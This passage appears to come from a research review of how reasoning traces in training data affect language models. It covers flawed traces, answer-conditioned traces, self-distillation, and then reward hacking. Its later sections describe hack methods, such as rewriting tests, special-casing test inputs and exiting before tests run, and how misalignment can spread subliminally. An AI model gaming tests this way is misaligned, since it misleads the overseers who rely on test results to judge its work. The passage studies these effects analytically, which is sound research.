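These results are only indirect evidence about mismatch, because a wrong trace often supports its own wrong answer. If a model calculates that 4 boxes of 6 eggs hold 26 eggs, subtracts 5 and answers 21, the answer follows from the trace even though both are wrong. Training on this sample encourages the model to rely on its trace. Bhambri and colleagues' incorrect traces encourage a model to ignore its trace, because it can give the right answer only by disregarding the fact it has just copied.

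Chandra and colleagues also found the mismatched kind among their correct-answer traces. In one problem, a student must choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of algebra and geometry. The trace first counted 3 programmes with both mathematics courses. For programmes with only algebra, and again for those with only geometry, it counted the ways to choose one of the three remaining courses when it should have chosen two. There are three ways to do either, so the trace still reached the correct total of 9.

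In a separate experiment, Chandra and colleagues prompted Gemma-2-27B to write completely flawed solutions to MATH problems, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with Gemma-2-27B's correct-answer traces. The 2-billion-parameter model scored 23% when trained without flawed traces, 18% when they made up a quarter of the data, 14% at half, 12% at three quarters and 8% when every trace was flawed. The researchers describe the 18% result as tolerance of moderate errors, since it still matches training on human solutions, but it is more than a fifth lower than the model's accuracy without flawed traces. The 8% result is worse than the 12% the model scored before any fine-tuning, without examples in its prompt.

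The contrast with the random digits supports the averaging explanation, although the models differ greatly in size. An invented formula looks like a real one and causes errors in the steps that follow. Chandra and colleagues cite an earlier study by Havrilla and Iyer that found the same distinction. Models tolerated many isolated miscalculations, but even a few errors that corrupted all the later steps harmed them considerably.

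### Removing the flawed traces

If flawed traces do harm, removing them should help. In *Self-Training Meets Consistency*, Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak (2024) tested a stricter filter than checking only the answer. They had a model write 16 traces for each multiple-choice question, then used each trace to answer follow-up questions about whether each option was correct. They kept a trace if it led to the right answer and to few mistakes on the follow-up questions.

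On three sets of questions about logic, science and common sense, this filter beat the ordinary one by 0.7 to 1.7 points for Llama 3 8B and by 0.5 to 1.0 points for Gemma 7B. The effect is small but appears in all six comparisons. These gains may understate the benefit of removing invalid traces, because the filter does not test validity itself. A trace that contained only the claim that option C is correct and the others are wrong could pass every follow-up question.

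Leaving out the traces made a much bigger difference in some cases. On the logic questions, Llama scored 77.4% and Gemma 81.9% after fine-tuning on answers alone, compared with 66.1% and 67.9% after fine-tuning on the filtered traces. As in the work by Zhu and colleagues, whether to use traces on a task could matter more than how carefully to filter them.

A filter removes whole traces, while process supervision gives feedback on individual steps. Uesato and colleagues audited GSM8K solutions as part of a 2022 comparison of process and outcome supervision, which used a 70-billion-parameter model and also measured wrong answers. Their simplest form of process supervision was fine-tuning on human-written solutions. In the last three rows of the table, a reward model trained to predict whether a solution is correct helped select the final output from 96 samples.

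| Training and selection | Wrong answers | Flawed traces among correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checks only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answer checks, with a reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions, with a reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions, with a reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

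Without a reward model, supervising the steps cut the rate of flawed traces by almost half but changed the rate of wrong answers by only about one percentage point. The trace figures are noisy, but the same pattern appears with a reward model.

Reward models trained only on answer labels also reduced the number of flawed traces. Uesato and colleagues found that these models' scores agreed more closely with human judgments of the steps than with those labels. They warn that this may be specific to GSM8K, where models rarely get the short arithmetic problems right by accident.

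*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared ways of training a reward model on the harder MATH problems. Labeling each step worked better than giving the whole solution a single label, regardless of the amount of training data. Whole-solution labels also worked better when they came from a model trained to judge steps than from a check of the final answer, because that model could reject solutions that reached the right answer through incorrect reasoning.

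Both comparisons predate models like R1. They show that answer errors and step errors can change separately, but the size of the effect may be quite different in current models.

### Does tolerance of errors make content irrelevant?

Some researchers conclude from results like these that traces must help through their format, style or length. They argue that a model cannot be learning from what the steps mean if it learns almost as well from wrong steps as from right ones. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that their models learned the structural pattern of the traces and ignored the meaning. Kambhampati and colleagues speculate that the tokens act as a scaffold that helps a model fit the solutions.

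One objection is that a trace with a wrong answer can still be mostly right. Chandra and colleagues read ten wrong-answer traces from Gemma-2-27B and found only minor problems in six. The sample is tiny, but the experiment with deliberately flawed traces also supports the objection. The student found those traces about as easy to predict as the correct ones, with a starting loss of 0.59 compared with 0.57. If style were all that mattered, accuracy should have stayed near 23%, but it fell to 8%.

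This objection does not apply to the random digits. When 70% of digits are random, an equation with five digits, such as 12 + 5 = 17, stays intact less than 1% of the time, so the model must have been able to add before this training. A pretrained model may need only a few thousand examples to start using a skill it already has, and errors in those examples would then matter less than they would for a model learning the skill for the first time.

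Several results support this. Li and colleagues let models attempt each olympiad problem several times before fine-tuning and counted the best attempt. Between 2 and 16 attempts were enough to match the same model after fine-tuning on long traces, so the models could already solve many of these problems, just not reliably. Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, solved fewer than 10% of them even with eight attempts, and it gained little from fine-tuning on correct traces. Chandra and colleagues also found that errors in traces did much more harm when models lacked the skill. On Countdown, which their models could not solve at all without examples, training on traces with correct answers raised scores by 16 to 20 points more than training on traces with wrong answers.

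Training from scratch removes the problem of earlier knowledge. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, 2026) trained tiny transformers on arithmetic modulo 97 with one written step, such as 2 × 9 − 19, then 18 − 19, then 96 (which equals −1 modulo 97). In some examples they replaced the 18 with a random number but left the answer at 96, making the trace mismatched. They also corrupted some of the questions, so neither the question nor the step perfectly predicted the answer.

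After training, they changed the written step and checked whether the answer changed too. When few training steps were wrong, it nearly always did. Above a critical level of noise, which depended on how many questions were corrupted, the models increasingly ignored the step and calculated the answer from the question. Models trained on clean data could have skipped the step and got the same answers, but they used it. The researchers attribute this to a preference for simpler rules, because finishing the calculation from the written step takes one operation and starting again from the question takes two.

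These models are much smaller than a 32-billion-parameter one, but they show that the strong conclusion does not follow, because a model can tolerate some false steps in its training data and still depend on the content of the steps it writes.

Most of the evidence for tolerance of wrong steps also comes from benchmarks that score only the final answer. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check the trained models' reasoning by hand and relied on answers and code tests. Uesato and colleagues' two simplest models would have scored almost the same on such a benchmark, although one wrote flawed traces almost twice as often. On bAbI, the Qwen model that never retrieved the right facts would have scored higher than the one that retrieved them for a quarter of the questions.

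## Traces written with the answer already known

Outcome filtering produces no training examples for questions that a model always gets wrong, and those are often the ones a developer most wants it to learn. Developers also have many questions with good answers but no reasoning, because writing an answer takes less work than explaining how to reach it. They therefore often show a model both the question and the answer and ask for the reasoning in between, which produces an answer-conditioned trace.

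In 2022, STaR trained GPT-J partly on traces written with the answer already known. When the model failed a question, Zelikman and colleagues asked it again with the correct answer in the prompt, for example by writing "CORRECT" beside one of five options. If the new trace ended in that answer, they added it to the training data without the hint, as if the model had answered unaided.

Hinted second attempts raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K, where they supplied traces for only 0.5% of the training questions, accuracy rose from 10.1% to 10.7%. In long addition, they let the model learn sums of several lengths at once, instead of mastering each length before the next. The CommonsenseQA gain came from both the hinted traces, which covered 8.5% of the questions, and a larger set of ordinary traces, since the model solved 78.2% of the questions without a hint, compared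 with 69.7% in the basic loop.

Lee and colleagues later compared STaR with a method that gives no hints but samples many varied traces per question. The method without hints did better in all six comparisons, by 1.0 to 8.5 points, though the extra variety could explain the difference.

### The charge against these traces

In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that answer-conditioned traces don't match the conditions in which the trained model will reason. The model writing the traces sees both the question q and the answer a, so it samples a trace r from p(r | q, a), while the trained model has to produce r from q alone. Peng, Chen and colleagues expect the trained model to pick up a confident, linear style that fails when it doesn't know the answer in advance.

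Bayes' rule relates the two distributions:

p(r | q, a) = p(r | q) · p(a | q, r) / p(a | q)

A trace is probable given the answer if the unaided model might well write it and it tends to lead to that answer. In outcome filtering, the model writes a trace r for question q with probability p(r | q), then gives the correct answer a with probability p(a | q, r), and the filter keeps only the samples with the correct answer. The share of kept samples that contain r is the product of these two probabilities divided by the overall success rate, p(a | q). By Bayes' rule, this share equals p(r | q, a), the probability of the trace given the answer.

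Correct samples that a model wrote without seeing the answer already follow p(r | q, a), the distribution of reasoning given the question and the answer. If training on that distribution were the problem, ordinary outcome filtering would have the same problem. Knowing the answer is therefore not a problem in itself.

A model with the answer in its prompt doesn't necessarily sample from this distribution. Bayes' rule gives the distribution for a model that writes the trace before the answer. A model that has already read the answer continues as text usually does after a question and its answer, which may be with a short justification. We write its distribution as w(r | q, a).

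In the 48 ÷ 4 + 5 example, suppose an unaided model writes the correct derivation 20% of the time and "it is 17 because 17 is right" 0.1% of the time, and always answers 17 after either. Outcome filtering then keeps 200 derivations for every circular trace. A prompted writer might produce the two equally often. Its circular traces don't justify the answer, and the unaided model would rarely have written them. A valid trace can also be unlikely, for example if it opens with a clever substitution that nobody would try without knowing that it works. Such a trace is not mismatched, but it may still be hard to learn from.

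### Correcting for the writer

Some training methods treat the trace as a latent variable, meaning one that the data leaves out. The data contains only q and a, so the model should make a probable given q, whatever trace it uses on the way:

log p(a | q) = log Σ p(r | q) · p(a | q, r)

with the sum running over all possible traces. The gradient of this quantity is

∇ log p(a | q) = E[ ∇ log p(r, a | q) ]

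where the expectation is over traces drawn from p(r | q, a). This is the fine-tuning gradient for traces from the Bayes distribution, so the method needs samples from that distribution, or a correction for samples from another one.

One correction is to weight each trace by p(r | q) · p(a | q, r) / w(r | q, a). If the prompted writer produces the derivation half the time and the circular trace half the time, their weights are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, which restores the ratio of 200 to 1. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that hinted traces could be seen as samples from such a substitute distribution, but STaR gives them full weight.

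*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) presents TRICE, an algorithm that avoids calculating weights. It begins with one trace per question, from a writer that may see the answer. At each update, the model writes a new trace from the question alone, which replaces the stored one only if it leads to the correct answer. In the basic version, the model then trains on whichever trace is now stored. As the model learns to solve questions without seeing the answer, its own traces replace the hinted ones.

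This correction is slowest on the hardest questions, which were the reason for using hints. Weighting has a similar weakness. If the unaided model would almost never write any of the available traces, a few of them can end up with nearly all the weight. Neither method guarantees valid traces, because even the exact Bayes distribution includes every lucky guess that passes outcome filtering.

### How a model writes when it can see the solution

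The size of the problem depends on how far a prompted writer departs from the Bayes distribution. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 on 100 mathematics problems that it solved between an eighth and half of the time. They varied what they showed the model and counted its uses of ten words that often express uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

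| What the model saw besides the question | Correct answers | Average tokens | Uncertainty words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A written-up solution without its trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, including its trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

A model that saw someone else's full reasoning trace wrote a brief, confident summary, very unlike its unaided work. Seeing only a written-up solution of about 640 tokens hardly changed the length or hesitant style of its reasoning. The shorter, more confident style therefore came mostly from having a trace to condense, rather than from knowing the conclusion in advance.

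Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned two copies of the same model, one on 800 correct unaided responses averaging about 12,000 tokens, and the other on 800 correct responses written with the full solution in view, averaging about 2,000. On AIME 2025, the original model scored 37.9%, the copy trained on unaided responses 40.0%, and the copy trained on responses written with the solution in view 12.7%. On MATH500, an easier set, they scored 92.2%, 90.9% and 65.5% respectively.

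This is strong evidence that training on correct traces can badly harm a model when the writer of the traces had too much help. Kim and colleagues attribute the damage to the loss of expressed uncertainty. However, the harmful traces were also only a sixth as long, and a model that learns to stop after 2,000 tokens may fail for that reason alone.

Self-distillation tests the helped writer in another way. A model writes a trace unaided, while a second copy of it, which can see a solution, gives its own probabilities for every next token. Training pulls the first copy's probabilities towards the second's. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* whether the second copy behaves as an ideal teacher would. The ideal teacher's probability for an output y is

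π*(y | q) ∝ p(y | q) · exp(R(y)/β)

where R is 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise, and a smaller β favours correct outputs more strongly. If β is 0.5, the ratio of each correct output's probability to each incorrect one's rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4. As β approaches zero, only correct outputs remain, and the formula becomes the Bayes distribution. Adhinarta and colleagues prove that for a single question, training towards this teacher moves the parameters in the same direction as reinforcement learning on correct answers.

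In practice, model copies that had seen the solution did not pass this test. In Qwen3 models, the training direction from two self-distillation methods matched the ideal direction on new problems less closely than GRPO's did, and often pointed away from it. One of the methods, SDPO, raised Qwen3-8B's score by 23.1 points on the coding problems it was trained on, measured with test cases the model had seen. On new problems, SDPO lowered the model's score by 2.5 points, while GRPO raised it by 3.7.

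Kim and colleagues found that SDPO cut their distilled model's AIME 2024 score by about 40% when the second copy saw the full solution. The score fell less when that copy saw only the written-up solution. *Tailoring Teaching to Aptitude* (2026) also found that training a model towards its solution-seeing copy made responses shorter and less uncertain but no more accurate. Training it away from that copy briefly improved on the original model, but then led to long responses without useful reasoning.

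The results are mixed. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a gain of 10.5 points when the second copy sees a solution that reaches the same answer as most of the model's attempts. Showing it only the answer produced about a third of the gain, roughly the same as showing it a solution to a different problem, so most of the benefit came from reasoning about the specific problem. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same solutions gained only 1.4 points, which is less encouraging for developers who train directly on written traces.

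### Measuring dependence on the answer

Peng and colleagues propose three measures of anchoring, their term for how strongly an answer influences a trace. The answers in their experiments are full replies to users' questions from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. A model polished these replies over several rounds.

Lexical anchoring measures how much of the answer's wording appears in the trace:

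A_lex = Σ idf(w) · min(n_r(w), n_a(w)) / Σ idf(w) · n_a(w)

Both sums run over the content words w that are in the answer but not in the question. n_r(w) and n_a(w) are the number of times w appears in the trace and in the answer, and idf(w) is a weight that is larger for rarer words. A score of 1 means the trace contains all of these words as often as the answer does.

Trajectory anchoring measures how much easier it is to predict the trace when the answer is visible:

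A_traj = average over t of [ H(next token | q, r before t) − H(next token | q, a, r before t) ]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If four next words are equally likely without the answer and two are equally likely with it, the entropy falls from 2 bits to 1, so that position contributes 1 bit. To save computation, Peng and colleagues measure this drop at five points in each trace.

Probabilistic anchoring measures how much easier it is to predict the answer after reading the trace:

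A_prob = [ ℓ(a | q, r) − ℓ(a | q) ] / (−ℓ(a | q))

Here ℓ is the average base-2 log probability of the answer's tokens, and scores are clipped to the range from 0 to 1. If the trace raises ℓ from −2 to −1.5, it removes a quarter of the surprise, so the score is 0.25.

A low score on this last measure is not always good. Its numerator is almost the same as Lee and Hockenmaier's score for how much a trace helps, and it has the same weakness, because a sound derivation and a circular trace can both score close to 1. Peng and colleagues accept that valid reasoning predicts its answer to some extent and treat only unusually high scores as suspicious.

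They had Qwen3-4B-Thinking write traces under four sets of instructions. The first asked for an explanation of the answer. The second told the model three times not to reveal or hint at the answer in the explanation. The third, a harsher version, added that the model would be "severely punished by the Almighty Ruler" for any leak. The fourth used their own skeleton method. The table rescales the scores so that 0 is the average for traces written from the question alone.

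| Instructions | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Hide it, with a threat | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the overlap in wording but made its choice of words depend more on the answer. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who keep thinking of a white bear because they are trying not to. They think the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid revealing it. They list ways to test this on the model's internal activity but leave them to future work.

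There may be a simpler explanation. Trajectory anchoring compares a reader who knows the answer with one who doesn't. Once a trace states part of the answer, both readers know that part and the gap between them narrows. If the trace avoids stating it, the reader who doesn't know the answer stays uncertain for longer, so the score could rise even if the writer isn't monitoring anything.

The effect is also fragile. On Qwen3-8B, trajectory anchoring rose only from 49.6 to 50.8 with the plain instruction to hide the answer, and to 50.4 with the threat. Peng and colleagues report that an earlier measure, based on how entropy varied along the trace, no longer showed a reliable increase after recalibration. They replaced it because it didn't compare traces written with and without the answer and was sensitive to trace length.

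### Writing a skeleton first

In the skeleton method, the writer first makes a numbered plan. Each step has one of eight tags, such as planning, inference, checking or backtracking, and a short description of the operation without its result. For example, the writer might put "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". The writer then expands the plan into a full trace.

The plan can carry only limited information about the answer. Each choice among eight tags conveys at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so the tags in a ten-step plan convey at most 30 bits. The descriptions and the number of steps can reveal more. But the writer still sees the answer while expanding the plan, and the calculation doesn't limit how much information enters at that stage. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the measured scores instead.

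In a second version, they fine-tuned a large Qwen model to write in this format and trained students on its output. As written in the paper, the students' training loss conditions both the plan and the trace on the answer. This is odd because the original complaint was that a model won't have the answer when someone asks it a question.

Peng and colleagues compared the methods by fine-tuning student models on 100,000 LMArena questions with traces from each method. The table gives the scores for Qwen3-8B. ArenaHard tests open-ended requests, MultiChallenge tests long conversations, and GPQA-Diamond is a hard 198-question subset of GPQA.

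| Training traces | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | not reported | not reported | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Explain the answer | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Hide the answer | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Hide it, with a threat | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton first | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton from fine-tuned writer | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

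The skeleton methods did best on every test here, and the fine-tuned version also led for three other students. Planning might improve a trace even without reducing anchoring, so these results don't establish that reduced anchoring explains the gains. When Peng and colleagues mixed the planning into the trace instead of finishing the plan first, the ArenaHard score fell from 59.5 to 52.2, close to the 50.8 for plain explanations.

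### What caused the fall on AIME

The most striking result is that accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 70.0% to 33.3%, a drop of 11 problems out of 30. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that rationalised traces "actively teach harmful reasoning patterns", but their untrained baseline differs from the trained models in much more than rationalisation.

Peng and colleagues point out that the training data contained nothing comparable to competition mathematics. The traces may also have been far too short. Those in the anchoring experiments averaged around 350 tokens, whereas Kim and colleagues' model needed about 13,000 on difficult problems, and they report that Qwen3-8B writes even more in its thinking mode. If the 100,000 training traces were similarly short, four passes through them could train a model to stop writing long calculations, whether or not the traces' writer had seen the answers.

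Peng and colleagues compare answer-conditioned traces with forward traces, which are written without seeing the answer, only on ArenaHard. Using a subset of 16,000 examples, they report 45.2 for forward traces and 44.0 for plain answer-conditioned ones. Traces written under instructions to hide the answer scored 45.5, or 45.8 with the threat, slightly better than forward traces despite having higher trajectory anchoring. When they repeated the comparison with Kimi2.5 as teacher and judge, forward traces scored 37.8 and plain answer-conditioned ones 35.4. Plain answer-conditioned traces therefore scored 1.2 to 2.4 points lower on the kind of task the students had trained for. The paper doesn't report an AIME score for students trained on forward traces, so it is unclear whether they would have stayed near 70% or also dropped to 33%.

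The better version of the skeleton method recovered 10.9 of the 36.7 lost points, about 30%, or roughly three problems. For Qwen3-32B, which fell from 73.3% to 56.7%, it recovered 2.5 of the 16.6 lost points, or 15%. These percentages show how much the style of the traces mattered. They could overstate the part due to rationalisation, since the skeleton changes a trace's structure as well as its anchoring, or understate it, since skeleton traces are still anchored. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how much of the fall was due to rationalisation, and its results are consistent with a share close to zero.

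A decisive control would train two students for the same amount of time on correct traces from the same writer, for the same mathematics problems and matched for length. One student's traces would be written without the answer and the other's with it. Mathematics suits this test better than chat, where a trace written without the answer would usually lead to a different reply, so the two sets of traces would no longer end in the same answers. A third student should be trained on only those answer-conditioned traces that the unaided model could plausibly have written. If the Bayes argument is right, this student should do about as well as the one trained on traces written without the answer.

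Kim and colleagues already have a promising source for the answer-conditioned traces. When their model was given only a written-up solution, its responses were nearly as long as its unaided ones, and 78% of them were correct. Fine-tuning on the correct responses and comparing the result with their model trained on unaided traces would remove most of the difference in length between the two sets of training traces.

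## Correct outputs paired with reasoning about a different aim

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that returns the smallest of three numbers. One of the tests in the request wrongly expects the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 to be 20. The model's trace contains a note about the mistake, a proposal to add a special case so that the code passes anyway, and a decision to write the correct logic first. The model then writes the correct function. Outcome filtering would keep this sample, although part of the trace is about how to get past the tests.

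This trace is arguably not mismatched, because the special case is only a suggestion and the rest of the reasoning supports the code. Another trace from the same dataset is clearly mismatched. The task was to return the largest of three numbers, and the reasoning includes a plan to return the first number in some cases to pass an incorrect test, but the code always returns the largest. Both traces include reasoning about an aim that the developer did not want, and a model trained on them might adopt that aim even though the code does not carry it out.

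### Reward hacking

The unwanted aim here is reward hacking, which Anthropic defines as taking actions that achieve high reward despite violating the intent of a request. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, give a formal version. Their models solve Countdown number puzzles, and can edit both the file that states the problem and the file that tests the solution. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward is 1 if the model's expression really reaches the original target using each number once. A hack is any attempt with

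R_proxy = 1 and R_true = 0

A model can pass a test by rewriting it so that it always passes, or meet a target by changing it to a number the model can reach. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes two other hacks: writing a program that exits before any test has run, and special-casing, where the program recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs.

Strictly, reward hacking requires a reward to exploit, but researchers also use the term more loosely for behaviour that a careless grader would reward, even when there is no grader. The looser sense applies to the main experiment on this question, which used supervised fine-tuning and gave the models no reward.

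### Removing the hacks but keeping the traces

In 2025, a group of researchers tried to produce a reward hacker by training only on honest outputs. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took coding problems that came with tests, one of which was wrong, so that only special-cased code could pass them all.
2. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write traces and solutions under a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the request. It told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, or it would not be rewarded. A language model judged 28% of the solutions to be hacks.
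3. They sampled ten solutions per problem, kept one that was not a hack, and filtered the result again. This left 146 examples, many of which they also checked by hand.
4. They removed the system prompt and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the problems, traces and honest solutions.
5. They tested the model on new problems from the same dataset.

The fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original. When the system prompt stayed in place during training, hacking fell, as expected from training on honest solutions.

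The researchers also report that removing the prompt and training on honest solutions produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on only hacks. This comparison makes the effect look larger than it is, because the ordinary training kept the instruction to hack, and a model trained that way could learn to hack only when told to.

Most of the traces were not especially suspicious. Half of the 146 traces mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% identified a test as wrong. Programmers normally want to pass tests, so even the 32% includes innocent traces. The researchers sampled ten examples at random and considered two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent. One of the innocent traces gave the formula for the sum of a geometric series, noted that a ratio of 1 needs separate treatment, and went straight to the code.

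They then trained three larger OpenAI models on the same examples from GPT-4o-mini. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1, which already had high hack rates. But all the models hacked more after training without the prompt than with it.

### How honest solutions could lead to more hacking

A simple calculation shows how the same data could raise hacking in one model and lower it in another. Let t be the share of a model's traces that discuss getting past the tests, x the hack rate after such a trace, and y the hack rate after any other trace. The overall hack rate is

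h = t·x + (1 − t)·y

Suppose models hack in 40% of the traces that discuss getting past the tests and in 1% of the traces that don't. A model that discusses this in 5% of its traces hacks about 3% of the time, while one that discusses it in 90% of its traces hacks 36% of the time. If both learn to discuss it in half of their traces and the two hacking rates stay the same, both will hack about 21% of the time, which is an increase for the first model and a decrease for the second.

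The honest solutions should also lower x, but x would have to fall from 40% to about 5% for the first model to end up no worse than it started. Training on 146 honest solutions might not achieve that. Without the system prompt, the model assigns low probability to sentences about special-casing, so they add a lot to the training loss. The honest code adds little because it is easy to predict once the trace contains the correct logic. The model therefore gets much more practice at raising the idea of a hack than at resisting one.

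These numbers are invented, and other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. But the calculation explains why training on honest outputs may not produce an honest model. It also predicts that training on such examples for longer should eventually reduce hacking if x keeps falling after t has stopped rising.

### Did the traces cause it?

The argument that the traces taught the model to hack has three premises:

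1. All the solutions in the training data were honest.
2. Hacking rose after training.
3. Only the reasoning in the traces could have caused the rise.

The second premise, the result itself, is the least doubtful of the three, though it is limited to one coding dataset and a multiple-choice version of that dataset.

The first premise could be false if the judge missed some hacks. It did miss two or three special-cased solutions, which the researchers found by hand and removed. Others may remain, but a handful probably couldn't explain the result.

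Khalifa and colleagues trained models on data that contained a few hacks. They had OpenAI's o4-mini write solutions to Countdown problems and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests, about 1.2% of which were hacks. At that rate, 146 examples would include about two. After five passes through this data, their models still almost never hacked. Hacking rose sharply only when they then trained the models by reinforcement learning with a reward for passing the tests, and it reached 96% in one Qwen model. The experiment with the removed prompt had no such second stage.

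The multiple-choice version is stronger evidence that missed hacks don't explain the rise in hacking. The model chose between an honest program and a special-cased one, so no judge was needed to identify hacks, and hacking still rose.

The control with the prompt left in place is also evidence against missed hacks as the explanation, since they would have been in its training data too. But it doesn't rule them out, because training on a missed hack without the instruction to hack teaches a model to hack unasked, whereas keeping the instruction teaches the model to obey it.

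### Signals that a reader cannot see

The third premise could fail if the examples conveyed a tendency to hack through something other than their readable meaning. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiments in which Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025. For example, they told a teacher that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers sometimes developed the same obsession.

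Reasoning traces can also carry traits in this way. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, report that students in the 2025 work became misaligned (inclined to harmful or dishonest behaviour) after training on numbers, code or traces from a misaligned teacher, even though the researchers had filtered signs of the trait out of the data.

The signal seems to lie in a few word choices. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a study of "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Leaving these positions out of the training loss removed most of the transfer. If GPT-4o-mini's variable names or phrasing differed slightly when it was told to hack, its honest code could have carried a trace of the instruction in the same way.

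Subliminal learning generally requires the teacher and the student to share a base model, so the researchers also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's examples. In every model, removing the prompt led to more hacking than leaving it in place, so they conclude that the effect is not purely subliminal. They allow that subliminal learning may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, where it was strongest.

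This test is good but not conclusive, because outsiders cannot easily check how closely OpenAI's models are related. Researchers also dispute what subliminal learning depends on. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The paper notes that OpenAI does not disclose the details of its fine-tuning, so it is hard to know whether that objection applies to GPT-4o-mini.

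Askin and colleagues show more directly that misalignment can spread without any readable message from the teacher. They fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to be misaligned, then used them as teachers for students that started from the same original models. In one method, the student wrote its own responses to harmless prompts, and the teacher supplied only the probability it assigned to each token. The student never trained on the teacher's text, yet it became misaligned, more so than students fine-tuned on the teacher's responses. The teacher determined which kinds of requests the misalignment spread to most, and the choice of data affected how much of it transferred.

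The GPT-4o-mini experiment used only text, which rules out this particular route. But the work by Askin and colleagues weakens the case for assuming that training on harmless-looking data is harmless.

### The effect of removing the prompt

Another explanation is that the model learned to behave as if the prompt were still there. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes context distillation, in which the same model serves as teacher and student. It resembles training on answer-conditioned traces, except that the teacher sees an extra prompt instead of the answer. Developers produce this effect deliberately. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), for instance, trains models to follow medical and safety instructions without needing them in every request.

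The GPT-4o-mini experiment is context distillation with a prompt that encourages hacking and a filter that removes the hacks, so it is not very surprising that some of the prompt's influence survived. But that influence was strong enough to outweigh training on only honest solutions.

Removing the prompt and learning from the traces could both have contributed to the increase in hacking. The control shows that the examples raised hacking only when the prompt was missing, so removing it was necessary for the increase. The model still had to learn the prompt's influence from something in the examples, and the traces are the obvious candidate because they discuss the tests openly.

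Inoculation prompting does the opposite. Khalifa and colleagues told a model to exploit the loophole during reinforcement learning, then tested it without that instruction. This nearly eliminated hacking in the test, although accuracy on the real task fell early in training and recovered only partly. Training on behaviour that a prompt already explains seems to have less effect on how a model acts without the prompt. Removing the prompt from the GPT-4o-mini data took away the explanation for all the talk about tests.

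### The missing controls

The most direct test of the traces' role would be to remove them and fine-tune on the honest code alone. The researchers agreed that this would be valuable but did not report doing it. They also agreed on the value of rewriting the traces.

The possible explanations make different predictions about these experiments:

| Experiment | Readable reasoning | Hidden signals | Missed hacks |
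|---|---|---|---|
| Train on the code alone | little or no rise in hacking | some rise possible | rise |
| Delete sentences about the tests | much smaller rise | similar rise | similar rise |
| Train an unrelated model | rise | little or no rise | rise |

The researchers ran a version of the last experiment, though the doubt about how unrelated the models were still applies. One of them also predicted that halving the share of traces that mention tests would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. These figures are guesses, but they suggest that even the researchers did not expect open discussion of the tests to explain the whole effect in GPT-4o-mini.

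One drawback of training on code alone as a control is that the resulting model might stop writing traces, and so hack less only because it no longer reasons about the tests before it answers. To avoid this, a second model could rewrite the traces, removing every sentence about the tests while keeping the length, the style and the rest of the reasoning. Making equally long edits to sentences about other things would show whether rewriting itself made a difference.

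*Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) provides some evidence about honest answers without traces. It first trained a Qwen model on a mixture of harmless examples and 605 demonstrations of reward hacking, which raised the model's score on a 0 to 100 hacking scale from 20.9 to 63.5. Deleting 151 of the demonstrations from the training data made no difference, but replacing them with good-faith answers to the same requests lowered the score by 21 points. Honest answers can therefore reduce hacking considerably, which makes it more likely that the traces raised it in GPT-4o-mini. However, nobody had told the writer of the good-faith answers to hack, so those answers should not have contained any hidden signal of that kind.

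Readable reasoning about the tests seems to be the best explanation for most of the effect, particularly in the models other than GPT-4o-mini. But this conclusion relies on ruling out alternatives, and an experiment that changed only the traces could still overturn it.

### When filtering out hacks is enough

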